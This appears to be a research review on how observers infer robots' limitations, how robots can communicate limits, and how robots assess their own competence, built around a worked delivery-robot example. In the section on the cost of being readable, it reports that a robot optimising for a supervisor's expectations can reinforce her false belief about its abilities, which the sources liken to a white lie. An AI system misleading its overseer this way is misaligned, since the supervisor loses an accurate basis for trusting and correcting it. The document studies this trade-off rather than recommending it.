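Chan and colleagues kept β at 10 in this comparison, so their observers couldn't lower it when the behaviour looked erratic. These results therefore need not conflict with those of Ghosal and colleagues, who improved their inferences about short-sighted people by fitting β.

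### Predicting behaviour without settling on a cause

Explanations that give different causes for an agent's behaviour may still lead to the same prediction of what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an observer can predict an agent in a new setting when she can't see the model of the world that guides it. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where she has watched it. She then considers every model of the world that fits her records, and rules out a decision only if another is better under all of them.

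Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In the observer's records, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Among these patients, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 works for half. The system will now treat patients who all take another drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. The observer might expect it to choose treatment 1, but she can rule out treatment 0 only if:

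P(level and recovery, with treatment 1) + P(level and no recovery, with treatment 0) > 1

The sum here is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The records don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new level, and the system may expect treatment 0 to work better for them. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the system's preference for treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, where a negative number means it prefers treatment 0. Neither term in the sum can exceed the share of patients who already had that blood pressure, so the observer can make a firm prediction only if the new conditions were common in her records.

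Records from several environments can help an observer narrow the range of decisions the robot might make. But if she knows only that something will change, and not how, she can't rule out any decision. Even if she had watched the delivery robot for years, she couldn't be sure which route it would take after an unspecified change to the ramp.

Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. If the agent's beliefs about the original setting may be slightly wrong, the range in the medical example widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the agent can't reliably distinguish options of similar value, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by more than a set amount. The agent may also pursue a proxy for the recorded outcome. If at least 90% of recoveries count as successes by the proxy, the observer can limit the preference to between −0.64 and 0.82. If she doesn't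 know how the proxy relates to recovery, the preference could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

### Tests for the delivery robot

Besides watching the robot, an engineer can set up test trips on which the possible causes lead to different choices. Each row of the table describes a robot whose behaviour has only one of these causes, and the columns show which route it takes in each test.

| Cause | Usual trip | Route A's costs moved later | Gate instead of ramp | After 100 more climbs | Parcel worth 45, B costs 18 |
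|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error, β = 0.5 | A on 73% of trips | A on 73% | A on 73% | A on 73% | A on 85% |
| Fixed belief that it climbs 80% of the time | B | B | A | B | B |
| Planning horizon, h = 2 | B | A | B | B | B |
| Risk aversion, λ = 0.03 | B | B | B | B | B |
| Still learning, two successes in three climbs | B | B | A | Probably A | B |
| Ramp penalty of 3 in its objective | B | B | A | B | A |

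**Repeating the usual trip.** With β = 0.5, the probability that random error produces five choices of B in five trips is 0.27⁵, or 0.0014. If the engineer first considers all six causes equally likely, those trips reduce the probability of random error to 0.03% and raise that of each other cause to about 20%. More trips of the same kind won't separate the remaining five causes. She should also consider lower values of β, but even completely random choice would produce ten trips by B in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, as long as the errors are independent.

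The engineer shifts route A's cost towards its later steps, changing the step costs from 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 to 0.5, 0.5, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25. The total is still 10, so a robot that plans to the end has no reason to change its choice. A robot with h = 2 now counts a cost of 1 for A and 2 for B, and switches to A. This version of the test misses slightly longer horizons. At h = 3, the robot counts 3.25 for A and 3 for B, so it stays with B. Setting the first five steps to 0.5 each and the last to 7.5 would make a robot with any horizon below 6 switch.

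To change the source of the risk, the engineer replaces the ramp with a gate in a flat corridor. A computer opens the gate at random on 90% of trips, and she enters this figure in the robot's planner. The costs and rewards are the same as for route A, so the robot faces the same gamble without relying on its climbing. A robot that doubts only its climbing values the gamble at 26 and takes it. A robot with λ = 0.03 values it at 23 and still prefers the guaranteed 24. A robot with h = 2 also refuses, because the first two steps have high costs, so the engineer should test the horizon first.

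The robot's choice at the gate can't distinguish risk aversion from general pessimism, because a robot that underestimates every chance of success, including the gate's, will also refuse the gamble. Halving all the rewards and costs may help tell them apart. A robot with λ = 0.03 then values route A at 12.4 and B at 12, and switches to A, because exponential utility makes it less cautious when the stakes are small. A robot with the wrong probabilities doesn't switch, but neither does one that uses conditional value at risk, whose caution doesn't depend on the reward scale.

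Giving the robot more practice can show whether it is still learning. A robot that is still learning won't choose the ramp itself, so the engineer has to order it to climb. If it keeps a plain average of its results, it has a 65% chance of preferring A after 30 more climbs and a 93% chance after 100. An engineer who stopped at 30 would wrongly rule out learning about a third of the time. The other robots don't change with practice. This includes the one with a fixed belief, because it doesn't update its self-model.

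**Looking for a different objective.** A robot with a ramp penalty makes no mistake by its own objective, so neither practice nor a longer horizon will change its choice. To separate the penalty from a false self-model, the engineer finds the parcel value at which the robot switches routes:

switching value = (extra cost of route B − ramp penalty) / (believed chance of a failed climb)

The extra cost of B is normally 6, and the robot switches at 30. This gives the engineer one equation with two unknowns. She gets a second equation by raising the extra cost to 8. If the robot now switches at 40, it believes that it fails 20% of the time and has no ramp penalty. If it switches at 50, it believes that it fails 10% of the time and has a penalty of 3.

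A real robot may have more than one of these limits. If it plans two steps ahead and also underestimates its climbing, it will switch to A when the engineer moves the costs, and she may think she has found the whole problem. But after she lengthens its horizon and restores the original costs, it will take B again. So she should repeat the usual trip after each repair.

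## How people read a robot's limits, and how a robot can show them

Most people who meet a delivery robot can't set up test trips for it. A visitor or supervisor sees it take a route and has to guess why. The robot can help by moving in ways that are likely to lead people to the right conclusion, or by explaining itself in words. To do either well, it needs a model of how people interpret what they see.

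### An observer who can be surprised

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes an observer who holds several models of the robot at once. The models may differ in the robot's goal, its costs or what its actions can do. The observer starts with a probability for each model and updates it by Bayes' rule as she watches. The Boltzmann rule is commonly used to calculate how probable the robot's behaviour is under each model. Its β then reflects the observer's limits as well as the robot's, because a low value can describe a person who can't tell which of two similar routes has the lower cost.

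The observer also allows for an "unknown model", the possibility that the robot is like nothing she has thought of. This model assigns every behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot moved at random, and she initially considers it less likely than her other models. It becomes more probable when the robot does something very unlikely under all the others. Without it, she would have to believe one of her other models, however strange the robot's behaviour.

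Suppose a supervisor has two models of the delivery robot. In one, the robot knows its true climbing rate of 0.9, and in the other it believes the rate is 0.8. She gives each model a probability of 45% and the unknown model 10%. Both robots follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5. She can imagine ten different trips, so the unknown model gives each a probability of 0.1. On one of them, the robot takes route B but adds an eight-step lap of the lobby, which lowers its reward to 16. Seven others are so wasteful that neither robot would ever make them. After a single trip, her probabilities are:

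| What she sees | Knows it climbs 90% of the time | Believes it climbs 80% of the time | Unknown model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Route B | 26% | 71% | 2% |
| Route B with a lap of the lobby | 12% | 33% | 55% |

### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Earlier researchers defined three ways in which a robot's behaviour can be easy to interpret, each with its own assumptions. Sreedharan and colleagues derive all three from a single model of the observer.

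Behaviour is explicable if the observer can account for it with a model she already has:

explicability = 1 − P(unknown model | behaviour so far)

In the table, routes A and B are both 98% explicable, and the lap of the lobby is 45%. A route can be explicable even if the supervisor doesn't know which of her models is right. If she also considers a robot that plans only two steps ahead, route B fits that model too. The route stays just as explicable, but she becomes less sure why the robot took it.

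Behaviour is legible if it reveals the true value of something about the robot:

legibility = P(parameter has its true value | behaviour so far)

The observer adds up the probabilities of all the explicit models in which the parameter has that value. Early work on legibility dealt only with goals, such as which of two cups a robot arm is reaching for. Sreedharan and colleagues credit Miura and Zilberstein with extending it to any parameter, and a limitation can be a parameter. If the delivery robot believes that it climbs 80% of the time, route B has a legibility of 71% for that belief. The figure drops to 38% if the supervisor divides her 90% equally among three explicit models. The third model is the robot that plans two steps ahead, which takes B with a probability of 0.88.

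The older definition of legibility left out the unknown model, so a robot could score well with absurd behaviour. Without that model, the supervisor would be 73% sure of the false belief after the lap of the lobby, the same as after an ordinary trip by B. Including it lowers her confidence after the lap to 33%, because she suspects that the robot is following a model she hasn't considered. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable behaviour is also illegible.

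Behaviour is predictable if the observer can tell what comes next:

predictability = P(rest of the behaviour | behaviour so far)

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a simpler version that counts the ways the robot could finish its task, in the observer's view. The fewer there are, the more predictable the robot is. Once the delivery robot has turned into the long corridor, anyone who knows the building can predict its next steps without knowing why it went that way.

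The three qualities can conflict. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine an office robot delivering coffee. Its manager thinks it may be delivering either coffee or mail. A route that suits both errands is explicable but doesn't reveal the goal. One that makes sense only for coffee is explicable and legible. A third route is equally inefficient for both errands but leaves the robot only one way to finish, so it is highly predictable. A fourth could lead only to the coffee delivery, but it is so roundabout that the manager may decide the robot is faulty.

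### Do people reason like this?

Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test their observer on people. Some of the best evidence that people infer causes from actions comes from infants. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), infants watched an agent reach two goals equally often, but with more effort for one. They then expected it to prefer the goal that had taken more effort. This held whether the effort came from a higher barrier, a wider gap or a steeper slope.

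Adults, however, seem to judge an agent's effort against how it usually moves rather than against the best possible route. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger found that people quickly learn an agent's quirks of movement and discount them when working out its goal. In a second experiment, participants explained in their own words what they had seen. Whether they attributed an unnecessary movement to a goal depended on how efficiently the agent usually moved, not on how wasteful the path itself was.

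A supervisor who has watched the delivery robot take route B for a year may therefore see nothing to explain. If it takes the ramp one morning, she may look for a special reason, even though A is the better route. The Bayesian observer model can represent this if the observer carries her probabilities over from one trip to the next. Someone who has often seen a robot do the same odd thing may also add a new model to her list, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't yet describe how people form new models.

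People also consider only some of the plans a robot might have. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 people part of an agent's path as it collected coloured shapes to build an object. Participants rated how likely the agent was to be building each of four objects. Several shapes of each kind lay on the grid, so the agent could build any object in many ways.

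The researchers compared these ratings with two models. The first is a full Bayesian observer, which considers every plan for every goal and evaluates how well the observed path fits each one. The second gives more weight to plans that would take little effort to finish from the agent's current position, and little weight to whether the earlier steps were a sensible way to begin. The second model's inferences correlated at 0.916 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.765 for the first. The full Bayesian model did worst when the agent still had several shapes to collect, and so many possible plans.

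Nakahashi and Yamada designed the nine puzzles so that the two models would disagree, and they tested only one kind of task. The full model matched a few participants better, and many participants showed a strong bias towards easily predicted plans. The result suggests that a visitor who meets the delivery robot near the end of route B will correctly guess that it is going to the desk, but may not ask why it passed the ramp. A robot designed to make her notice a limitation can't rely on her to compare its route with the alternatives.

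### Choosing informative examples

A robot can help people understand its objective by choosing which situations to show them. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing this with a simulated driverless car that trades off speed, comfort and distance from other cars. The car always drives as well as it can by its own objective. The method chooses which traffic situations people see it in so that a model of the viewer assigns the highest probability to the car's true objective. It adds these situations one at a time.

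An ideal viewer rules out every objective under which the observed manoeuvre would not be exactly the best one, and a single example was enough for her. Real viewers can't make such fine distinctions, so the researchers also modelled viewers who rule out an objective only if its best manoeuvre is clearly different from the one they saw. They tried three measures of difference: how much reward the observed manoeuvre would lose under that objective, how far apart the two paths are on the road, and whether the paths follow different strategies, such as merging in front of a car or behind it. In other models, a large difference makes an objective less likely without ruling it out.

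A delivery robot that knows its true climbing rate can use the same idea to show that it doesn't believe the rate is 0.8. With a parcel worth 20, it would take the ramp, but so would a pessimistic robot that believed the rate was 0.8, so the supervisor would learn nothing. With a parcel worth 31, the pessimistic robot would prefer route B, but only by 0.2. An ideal viewer who saw the robot take the ramp would rule out the pessimistic belief, but a real supervisor wouldn't notice such a small difference. With a parcel worth 50, the pessimistic robot would prefer B by 4, so taking the ramp is much better evidence.

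Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the answers of 161 who had paid attention. Each person saw examples chosen with one of the viewer models. They then predicted which of four manoeuvres the car would make in each of six new situations and rated their confidence, which counted against them if they were wrong. Most of the inexact models did little better than the ideal one, but the best, which ruled out objectives by the distance between paths, did significantly better (p = 0.025). The number of examples made almost no difference.

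But even the best model didn't do significantly better than picking examples at random (p = 0.23). People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. They predicted its behaviour worse than people who had seen no merging. When the researchers added examples to cover every strategy, the best model did beat random examples, though only just significantly (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Covering every strategy with randomly chosen examples was not enough to produce this improvement.

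By the same logic, the delivery robot should also show a trip on which it has good reason to avoid the ramp, because people who have seen only ramp trips may assume that the robot always goes that way. With a parcel worth 70, for example, route B is better by 1 even at the true climbing rate.

### Showing what an arm can reach

The driving study was about objectives, but a robot can use the same approach to show its physical limits. Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Show Me What You Can Do*, wanted people to know which parts of a table a robot arm can reach before they shared work with it. Their simulated observer holds a probability for every point x that the arm can reach it. She raises this probability for points near any path the arm's hand has taken:

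new belief(x) is proportional to old belief(x) × exp(−κ × squared distance from x to the path)

The larger κ is, the less she generalises from the path to the area around it.

The robot plans each demonstration by comparing the observer's current beliefs about its reach with the truth. It favours smooth paths through places that she wrongly thinks are out of reach, and tends to avoid places whose reachability she overestimates. After each demonstration it updates its estimate of her beliefs, so the next one usually covers new places. A further search chooses the best starting poses and targets for a fixed number of demonstrations.

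Gao and colleagues tested this online with 202 people and three simulated robots. Each person watched four demonstrations of a robot and then marked which points on a grid its hand could reach. They scored each answer by dividing the number of points that were both marked and reachable by the number that were marked or reachable. Viewers scored 65% higher on average with the new method than with one that planned each movement as if the viewer had learned nothing from the previous one. They scored 32% higher than with a method that moved the hand to unvisited points in turn.

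Participants then cleared four objects from a table with the robot, which could reach only two of them. A team earned the most if the person picked up the other two. Teams whose human member had seen the new demonstrations earned significantly more than teams in the first comparison group, but not significantly more than teams in the second. The correlation between knowing the arm's reach and earning more was only 0.2, perhaps because the task was too short to depend much on that knowledge.

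People were poor judges of how much they had learned. Their agreement that it was "easy to tell where the robot's hand can reach" had a correlation of only 0.11 with their accuracy. They also found the robot's reach easier to judge with the method that ignored their learning than with the one that visited points in turn, although they were less accurate with the first method. Asking users to predict what a robot can do is therefore a better test of whether they understand its limits than asking whether they feel they understand them.

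### Acting out a failed attempt

When a robot fails, onlookers may not see what it was trying to do. If an arm grips a cup and then stops, the cup may be too heavy, or the robot's software may have crashed. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a method for generating a movement that shows both the goal and the obstacle. The robot's hand stays where it got stuck, and the rest of its body moves as the hand would have moved if it could. A robot that can't lift a cup holds on to it and raises its elbow, and one that can't push a shelf moves its body towards it.

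To find such a movement, a computer solves this problem:

minimise (mismatch between how the elbow, shoulder and base move and how the hand should have moved) + (penalty for jerky motion)

The hand has to stay at the point of failure, and the robot must not collide with anything. Kwon and colleagues also tried copying the joint angles of a successful movement, but the elbow went down when the robot was trying to lift. When they made each part of the body copy its own movement from a successful attempt, the robot swung sideways when it should have pushed. In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, viewers preferred a fast attempt, a slower return and three repetitions.

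In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot that failed at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements, and the others saw the standard method at the time, in which the robot approached the object three times and failed. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% of the others. They also ranked the correct cause of the failure higher, at an average of 1.98 out of five compared with 3.02, and said they would be more willing to help the robot and to work with it again.

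The movements can't show whether the cup is too heavy or the robot too weak, and Kwon and colleagues accepted both as reasonable interpretations. The method also covers only tasks in which the hand reaches the object and can go no further, which excludes failures of grasping or vision. It would be of limited use to the delivery robot. Straining at the foot of the ramp might show that the robot is trying to climb and can't, but a single movement can't convey that one climb in ten fails.

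### When to explain and what to say

Words can convey a probability, a false belief or a short planning horizon, but constant explanations would be annoying. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a household robot that did something unexpected in a kitchen. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to open the dishwasher before collecting any cups because it can't open the door while holding things.

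For each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant wanted an explanation were 3.3 times as high. Participants also rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful):

| What the explanation contains | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The unexpected action alone | 1.53 |
| The overall goal alone | 1.59 |
| The facts that led to the action | 4.38 |
| Those facts and a further, unnecessary action | 4.06 |
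| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |

According to these results, a delivery robot that takes the long corridor should say something like "I am going this way because I often fail to climb the ramp" rather than "I am delivering a parcel".

Wang and colleagues turned the findings into two algorithms for robots whose software stores explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The first decides when to explain. For every action, it keeps a list of the actions the user expects to follow. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. The second algorithm decides what to say by collecting the conditions that led the robot to choose its current plan, including those inherited from the larger plans that contain it.

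Under the first rule, the delivery robot would explain its turn into the long corridor once and then stay silent. A supervisor who started work the following week would miss the explanation unless the robot kept a separate list for each user, which the method allows. Alternatively, the robot could explain itself whenever its behaviour would lead the Bayesian observer to assign the unknown model more than a set probability, as the lap of the lobby does. It would then stay silent on an ordinary trip by route B, which the supervisor can already account for, even if her explanation is wrong.

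People's expectations also depend on how the robot looks. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people a picture of one of three household robots and collected 1,800 explanations they would expect for its actions. Most referred to what the robot perceived, wanted or knew, and such explanations were more common for robots that looked more human. Few mentioned feelings or a choice between alternatives. The explanations were for chores the robot had done, so they don't show how people would expect it to talk about something it can't do.

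### Does naming a limit help?

People may like an explanation without learning anything useful from it. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a robot's performance helps people predict its success. They analysed the answers of 101 people who judged robot arms on 16 tasks, most of them kitchen chores. Before each task, participants saw some combination of a success rate and a description of a likely failure, either for the task itself or for a similar one. One such failure was trying to pick up an object other than the bottle of green tea the user had asked for. Participants then watched a video of a success or a failure, drawn at random according to the robot's real success rate.

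Only a success rate for the task itself improved their predictions significantly, to 61.9% correct. This is modest, because the tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, so always predicting success would have done at least as well. The researchers inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which may have understated people's accuracy.

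Descriptions of failures didn't improve predictions, although most participants called them useful. One likely reason is that describing how a robot fails leaves out how often it fails. A delivery robot that says "I sometimes fail on the ramp" may change a supervisor's predictions less than one that says "I fail on one climb in ten". Descriptions may still help people prepare, for example by standing ready to catch a vase, but the study didn't measure that.

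Naming a limitation was more useful when people could act on it. In the mug-carrying study from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people taught the arm. The method looks for gaps in what the arm has learned by checking how much the demonstrations vary. If a teacher always holds the mug upright but passes the laptop at many distances, the laptop may not matter to her, or she may have been concentrating on the mug. The robot tells her it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks her to demonstrate again with that in mind.

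The researchers measured how much three more demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's choice of movements, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst movements available. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot gave an explanation first. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without giving guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed how it would move. Seeing the robot's mistake didn't help people identify what it had failed to learn, even though the researchers had reminded them of all four aims of the task.

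The gain was small, and the explanation wasn't the only difference between the conditions. When the robot gave an explanation, the learning algorithm also gave extra weight to the feature the robot had named, on the assumption that the teacher had paid attention to it. The researchers made sure the explanation was always correct, so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot misidentifies its own limitation.

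*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes combining several of these methods in "capability onboarding", a structured first session in which users experience what a robot can and can't do before they use it unsupervised. The robot should show users who trust it too much the conditions under which it may fail, and demonstrate its abilities to those who trust it too little.

### The cost of being readable

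A robot that chooses its behaviour partly for an audience may do its job less well. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) models this trade-off with a robot that minimises a weighted sum of its plan's cost and the difference between that plan and the one a person would expect. Suppose a technician corrects the delivery robot's self-model, but the supervisor still expects it to take route B. If the penalty for surprising her is greater than 2, the robot will keep taking B, even though this adds 2 to the cost of each trip.

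It will also confirm her mistaken belief that it can't climb well. Sreedharan and colleagues compare such behaviour to a white lie, since it reinforces a false picture of the robot without any intent to harm. They suggest a restricted version in which the robot considers only the plans that are best by its own model and picks the one closest to what the person expects. It would then mislead only by omission. For the delivery robot, this would leave only route A. In Xie and colleagues' drone study, people mistook caution for capability, which shows a similar danger even when no communication is intended.

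Readable behaviour can also annoy people. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), a robot visited targets in an order chosen so that people could guess the rest after seeing the first one or two. People's predictions were most accurate at the point the robot had planned for. But when they had to predict the whole order in advance, they preferred the robot that took the most efficient route. Some found the robot that planned for guesses after the second target "misleading" and complained of its "weird starting points". The researchers suggest balancing predictability across all stages of a task. Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, warns that bad communication can be worse than none, for example when a robot distracts people with badly timed alerts.

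All these methods also depend on the robot's self-model. In Sreedharan and colleagues' definition of legibility, the "true value" of a parameter is its value in the model that drives the robot. If that model wrongly gives a delivery robot an 80% chance of climbing the ramp, the robot can convey the figure perfectly and the supervisor will still be wrong about the ramp. Gao and colleagues' method compares people's beliefs with the reach that the robot calculates from its own geometry. If that calculation leaves out part of the table, people will learn from the demonstrations to leave it out too.

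A clear explanation can make such an error harder to correct. If the robot says that it fails on one climb in five, a supervisor may sensibly tell it to stay off the ramp, and without more climbs neither of them will find out that the figure is wrong.

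## Self-assessment by robots that plan with an explicit model

A robot's self-assessment is its estimate of how well it will do, is doing or has done at a task. A robot that plans with an explicit model can use that model to make the estimate, for example by simulating a delivery hundreds of times before leaving its dock.

The robot's estimate of its chance of success changes as the task goes on. Before a trip by route A, a delivery robot with an accurate self-model estimates a 90% chance of success. Once it has climbed the ramp, the estimate rises to 100%, because nothing else on the route can fail. Over many trips, the robot can check whether its forecasts are calibrated, meaning that it succeeds on about 90% of the trips for which it predicted 90%. A single failed climb doesn't prove a 90% forecast wrong. A supervisor can use the early estimate to decide whether to send the robot, and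 later ones to decide whether to take over.

### Five factors

A low chance of success doesn't tell the supervisor what is wrong. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework that divides self-assessment into five scores, or factors:

| Factor | What the robot assesses | What it could reveal about the delivery robot |
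|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether its objective matches what the user wants | A stray ramp penalty |
| Model and data validity | Whether its model predicts what it observes | A believed climbing rate of 0.8 instead of 0.9 |
| Solver quality | Whether its planner finds good enough plans | A planning horizon of two steps |
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results of its plan are acceptable | A 10% chance of ending at −10 |
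| Past experience | How it has done on this task and similar ones | A record of only three climbs |

Neither random error nor risk aversion has a factor of its own. Random error will still affect the outcome assessment if the robot includes its own errors in the simulations. A cautious robot that takes route B, however, gets the same outcome score as any other robot that takes route B.

Israelsen and colleagues give full calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. They consider alignment especially hard to score, because nobody has a simple way to check that a robot's model includes everything that matters to its user. They suggest that the past-experience factor could use other robots' records. This would help a delivery robot that avoids the ramp and so never learns about it, as long as the other robots climb as well as it does.

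### Outcome assessment

The robot calculates its outcome assessment as follows:

1. The supervisor sets a threshold, the lowest total reward that she would accept.
2. The robot simulates its policy many times in its own model and records the total reward of each run.
3. It calculates the average gain above the threshold, counting runs below it as zero, and the average shortfall below the threshold, counting runs above it as zero.
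4. It combines the two averages into a score:

outcome score = (average gain − average shortfall) / (average gain + average shortfall)

The score is 1 if every run beats the threshold, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the average gain equals the average shortfall. Suppose the supervisor wants at least 20 from a trip by route A. With a climbing rate of 0.9, the average gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the average shortfall is 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the score is (9 − 3)/(9 + 3) = 0.5.

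| Threshold | Route A, climbing rate 0.9 | Route A, climbing rate 0.8 | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.13 | −0.27 | −1 |

The score depends heavily on the threshold. Route B always earns 24, so it gets the highest possible score at a threshold of 20 and the lowest at 25. A robot that picked the route with the best score would take B at a threshold of 20, although A earns more on average. Israelsen and colleagues use the score only to inform people, and the robot still chooses its policy using its ordinary objective.

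The score also does not capture some differences in risk. A route that ended at 21 on 90% of trips and at 17 on the rest would score 0.5 at a threshold of 20, the same as route A. Its worst result, however, is only 3 below the threshold, while route A's is 30 below.

The paper's main test case is a simulated truck that delivers doughnuts on a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. On one typical map, the researchers ran the best possible policy 10,000 times. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the score was below zero. A low score can therefore mean the task is hard, even if the planner is excellent. The score was −1 on a map where the truck could not escape and positive on one with several escape routes.

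The researchers then gave the truck a policy from a planner that had stopped too early. On the map with several escape routes, the score fell to −1. This forecast was correct, since the policy always did badly, but without the solver-quality score it would have misled a supervisor into blaming the map instead of the planning.

### Solver quality

The robot assesses its planner by comparing the total rewards that its policies earn in simulation with those earned by a trusted reference planner's policies. The reference planner has more time, memory or computing power than the robot can spare. The resulting score runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the planners do equally well and a lower score means that the robot's planner does worse. The score depends on which planner earns more on average, how large the difference is compared with the range of rewards across many tasks, and how much the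 two sets of results overlap.

Engineers run the reference planner in advance on a sample of tasks and train a model to predict its results on new ones, because a robot that could run the reference planner before every trip would not need a weaker one. For the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues used 341 randomly generated road networks to train one neural network to predict the reference planner's average reward and another to predict how uncertain that average was.

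Two other tests ran the planners side by side and varied how many steps ahead each one looked. On a map with 13 intersections, where the reference looked 9 steps ahead, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead scored between 0.99 and 1.01, while those that looked one or two steps ahead scored about 0.4. On a map with 45 intersections, where the reference looked 25 steps ahead, a planner that looked 10 steps ahead scored only 0.43. A robot that plans far enough ahead in one building may therefore need to warn its supervisor when it moves to a larger one.

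Looking further ahead didn't always help. On the larger map, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, better than any that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. The researchers suggest that planners in this middle range looked far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, which added penalties for delay.

A robot's score depends on the model of the robot that the reference planner uses. A delivery robot with a planning horizon of two steps would score below 1, because it takes route B when a reference planner that plans all the way to the desk would take A. But if the reference planner's model also contains a climbing rate of 0.8, both planners will choose B and the robot will score exactly 1.

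### Simulations repeat the model's errors

Suppose the supervisor closes route B for repairs and asks the robot whether it can deliver by the ramp. The robot believes that it climbs successfully 80% of the time, but the true rate is 90%. If it simulates 100 trips, about 80 will succeed, give or take 4. If it simulates 10,000, the success rate will almost certainly be within 1 percentage point of 80%. The extra simulations make the estimate more precise but no closer to 90%. With a threshold of 20, the robot will report an outcome score of 0.14 when the correct score is 0.50.

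Most of the data behind the scores come from the robot's own model of the task, and Israelsen and colleagues warn that a robot can at best "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". The five factors offer some protection, because a low score for model validity is a reason to distrust the outcome score. But the robot can't check its model against reality until it has a record of real trips, so on its first trip in a new building the supervisor has little evidence of whether the model is accurate.

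One way to check forecasts against outcomes is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If a robot's true chance of completing a climb is 0.9, it will average 0.09 by always forecasting 0.9 and 0.10 by always forecasting 0.8. The difference is so small that the robot will need dozens of climbs to detect it. The score measures only the quality of the forecasts, so a robot that fails every climb and always predicts failure gets a perfect score of 0.

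### Reassessing after a surprise

A forecast can also go out of date during a trip, for example if somebody leaves a trolley on the ramp. Rerunning the simulations every second would take too much computing. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) let the robot rerun them only when something unexpected happens.

Before the trip, the robot simulates the task, reports its outcome score, and stores the range of positions it expects to be in at each moment. During the trip, it regularly compares its actual position with these predictions by calculating a surprise index. This is the total probability, according to the robot's model, of every position less likely than the one it observed. An index near 1 means the position was expected, and one near 0 means it was very surprising. If the index drops below a set threshold, the robot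 simulates the rest of the task from where it is and reports a new score.

Suppose the delivery robot predicts that it will be 6 metres from its dock after ten seconds, with a standard deviation of half a metre. The index is 0.32 if the robot is actually 5.5 metres away, and 0.05 if it is only 5 metres away. A robot with a trigger level of 0.1 will reassess in the second case.

Conlon and colleagues tested the index on a simulated wheeled robot that followed a fixed path, with 20 runs in each condition. The index averaged 0.88 when the path crossed a rough patch that was in the robot's model, 0.16 when the patch was missing from the model, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the path.

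They then put the rough patch and the wall on the same path, left both out of the model, and asked the robot to arrive within 60 seconds of driving. A robot that reassessed at every step would have been confident at first, less confident at the rough patch after about 20 seconds, and almost without confidence at the wall after about 40. Raising the trigger level made the event-triggered scores follow this pattern more closely but required more computing. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, whereas each reassessment took 46 seconds on average because it ran ten detailed simulations. The researchers didn't count this time towards the 60 seconds, but on a real delivery a single reassessment could make the robot late.

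Reassessing helps most if the robot also corrects its model. In this experiment, the robot's sensor recognised the rough patch and the wall, and the robot added them to its model before simulating again. A robot that detected only that it was behind schedule would account for the lost time but still predict a clear path ahead.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) had a simulated robot deliver supplies to one of three destinations in an area with craters and dust. They compared three versions of the robot, each of which made 100 attempts. Two headed for the destination with the highest self-assessment score, but one assessed itself only once while the other reassessed after surprises. The third chose at random. When the obstacles stayed still, the version that assessed itself once did as well as the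 one that reassessed, and both beat the random one. When the obstacles moved without warning, the version that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than the other two. Its confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, so a supervisor can use the method to learn that a task has become easier.

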